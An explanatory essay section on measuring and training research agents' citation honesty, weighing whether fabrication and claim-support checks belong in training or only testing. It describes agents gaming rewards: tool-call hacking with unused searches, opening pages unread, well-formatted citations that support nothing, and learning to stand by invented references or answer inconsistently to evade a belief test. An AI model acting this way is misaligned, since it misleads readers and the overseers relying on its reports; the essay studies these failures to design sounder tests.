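Agents can also game a log. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which an agent trained by reward makes searches that have no effect on its reasoning. An agent trained to have no unread sources might likewise open every page and ignore the contents. Ma and colleagues make the agent state after each search whether the results helped and which ones it used. They then alter the evidence and reward the agent if its judgment changes accordingly. A tester could similarly change "one in nine" to "one in ninety" on a page the agent opens. If the report still gives one in nine, the agent probably didn't take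 the figure from that page.

Rewarding claim support directly can still leave room for bad citations, depending on how the reward is designed. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives support a weight of 0.6 in its citation reward and format a weight of 0.4, so an agent can earn points for well-formatted citations that support nothing. An AI judge rates a statement "partially supported" if the source backs more than half of it, so an otherwise accurate sentence with an invented number can still get that rating.

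In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how training affects whether citations support claims. They trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with evolving lists of criteria for each question, plus a separate reward for citations that support relevant claims. The agent's score on a benchmark that includes citation quality rose from 72.3 to 88.3. But when they split one training run into two, with and without the citation reward, the results were comparable, so the broader criteria probably accounted for most of the gain. The criteria could also be changed to penalise gaming, such as copying passages word for word to make citations match.

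These experiments don't show whether rewarding an agent for citing references that exist improves or worsens claim support. To find out, someone would have to train the same agent with and without an existence check and measure claim support in both versions. Su and colleagues had most of what this comparison needs.

### Testing only, or training too?

The argument for using the score in training is that developers may teach agents to fabricate if they reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources. Existence checks take little work, and Su and colleagues' results suggest that agents respond to checks on references. Keeping the score out of training just to preserve it as a clean test would leave readers with more false references.

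The argument against training on the score is that training can lower a count without fixing the fault behind it. The count of disowned references is the most vulnerable. It falls if the agent becomes honest, but it also falls if the agent learns to stand by its invented references when asked, or to answer differently each time so that it seems to have no belief about them. Either habit would make the agent worse while improving its score, and would make the belief test useless as evidence.

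A measure can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a score meant to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly. They never rewarded the model for this score, but it depended mostly on length, which they did reward. The score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An honesty test should therefore share as little as possible with the training reward.

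Outsiders can rarely tell which checks an agent's training reward includes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that developers typically release an agent's model and training data but not a version of the reward that others can run. Testers should at least ask which checks the developer used in training, and keep their own tasks private.

The best compromise is probably to train on existence, dates and claim support together, and to keep the belief test for evaluation. It is less clear whether to train on the check for unread sources. Training an agent to report accurately which pages it opened is fairly safe, because the software keeps the log and the agent can't alter it. But if the agent is trained merely to have every source in the log, it may learn to open pages without reading them.

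Keeping the belief test out of training doesn't protect it completely. Building ten versions of an agent and releasing the one with the fewest disowned references is also a weak form of training. The tester can look for signs of this problem by comparing versions. If fabricated references fall while unsupported or unsourced claims rise, the agent has probably learned to pass the check. If it stops disowning false references but keeps inventing them after failed searches, it may only have become better at maintaining that they are real.
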